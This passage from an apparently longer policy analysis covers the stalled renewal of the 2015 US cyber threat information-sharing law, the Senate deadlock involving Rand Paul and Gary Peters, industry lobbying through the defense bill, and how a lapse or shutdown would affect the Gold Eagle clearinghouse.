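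The senior official who warned at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law also said the law made the clearinghouse possible, according to The Record. That second claim is probably too strong for coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC has done since 1988, long before the law existed. But lawyers at large companies have to approve any regular exchange with the government, so the claim is more convincing for those companies.

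The earlier lapses don't seem to have caused a collapse in information sharing. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat information. He told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

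Daniel's second point matters more for Gold Eagle. Members of his alliance already had agreements, staff and habits of sharing when the law first lapsed, while a new clearinghouse has to persuade companies to start. The lapses are also a limited test, because one lasted six weeks and the other a few days, and many companies probably expected Congress to act. The Congressional Research Service warned that after a lasting expiry, companies' exchange of threat information, and even the market for cybersecurity services, might collapse without the law's explicit permissions. Experience so far gives little support for that warning but cannot rule it out.

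### The deadlock in the Senate

A long-term renewal has supporters in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies to restrict speech, and gave the example of sending FBI agents to Twitter or Facebook headquarters. He is also angry about CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

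Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that Paul was "the impediment". He has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Top Trump administration cyber officials want a plain extension, and the administration says it has already cracked down on the work Paul objects to. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech and said it had ended the work anyway, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

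Paul can reasonably reply that a later administration could resume the work unless Congress forbids it. That is a reason to pass his amendment, but not to hold up this law, which deals with information about threats to computers. Congress could address his concern in a separate bill without putting the protections at risk. A separate bill would give him less leverage, though, which is probably why he has tied the two together.

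| Proposal | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Peters's first bill | Extend the law through September 2035 without changes | Blocked in the Senate |
| Peters's second bill | Extend it to the same date, rename it and protect sharing during the 2025 lapse | Blocked in the Senate |
| Bill by Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee | Extend it through 2035 with some changes and a new name | Unanimous committee approval in 2025, but no vote in the full House as of October 2026 |
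| House version of the annual defense bill | Extend it for ten years | The House passed it on July 22, 2026 |

Peters's second bill addresses the uncertainty that every lapse in legal protection creates for companies. A company that shared a report during the October 2025 lapse could not know whether Congress would protect it retroactively, so a cautious lawyer would have told it to wait.

#### The November campaign

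The defense bill became the main hope for renewal because Congress has passed one every year for decades. On November 1, 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, asking them to keep the ten-year extension in the final version. The groups argued that AI was shortening the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack, so defenders had to share information faster. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, led the campaign. Banks and utilities were among the industries behind it, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

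The Senate's version of the defense bill did not include the extension, and Paul had objected to earlier attempts to add one. The Senate had also failed to advance its version in a procedural vote on July 14.

Some supporters want more than a plain extension of the law, which does not specifically mention AI. GAO reported that the law's age made it difficult to report AI-specific threats, and its 16 policy options included long-term liability protection for information sharing. Bureaucracy Times noted that the report did not mention that the existing protection would expire three weeks later.

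Daniel preferred a medium-term renewal of the current text to give Congress time to update it. He thought the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but wanted them to mention threats such as distillation attacks on AI models. The Congressional Research Service listed further gaps, including the computers that control pipelines and power plants, and devices that connect networks, such as home routers. It also raised the option of requiring some companies to share threat information. The existing wording still works fairly well for Gold Eagle's main job, because a flaw in a software library is a security vulnerability whether a person or a model found it.

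The committee's leadership may change in January. Peters is retiring, and Roll Call reported before the midterm elections that Paul could seek to lead the health committee instead. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored Peters's plain extension.

### The position in early December

Congress does not appear to have passed a long-term renewal by early December. Another short extension looks more likely, because federal funding also runs out on December 11 and lawmakers have only a few working days to prevent a shutdown. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who supports a plain ten-year extension of the 2015 law, expected a stopgap into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February.

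A new stopgap would protect companies only if it also extended the 2015 law. The September bill did, and a new one probably would too. But the stopgap might not pass. Four senators who caucus with the Democrats said in November that any short-term deal had to restrict spending on the war with Iran.

If the law lapsed, companies could still send reports to Gold Eagle, and the executive order would still require the Treasury to have a clearinghouse. CISA's patching deadlines for federal agencies come from a different statute. The Automated Indicator Sharing system could probably continue as well, because the Department of Homeland Security began building it under other powers. The protections would continue for information companies shared before the lapse.

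If the law lapsed, it would not protect new reports. The law could indefinitely protect a report of the vendor's flaw that Alder Creek made on December 10, but if Alder Creek waited until December 14, after a lapse, it would have to rely on its contract, the 2002 program or the vendor's goodwill. Competitors that shared information would also lose their antitrust exemption, though the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

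A lapse would not excuse companies from reporting attacks when other laws require it. A 2022 law will impose a broader reporting duty on critical infrastructure companies once CISA issues the necessary rule. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule, and the White House has been reviewing it since October 1, 2026.

A shutdown could do Gold Eagle more immediate harm than the loss of legal protection. Agencies without funding must suspend nonessential work and may send staff home. The administration has not said publicly which of the clearinghouse's staff would stay. If both happened, companies could hesitate to send reports while the government had fewer people to read them.
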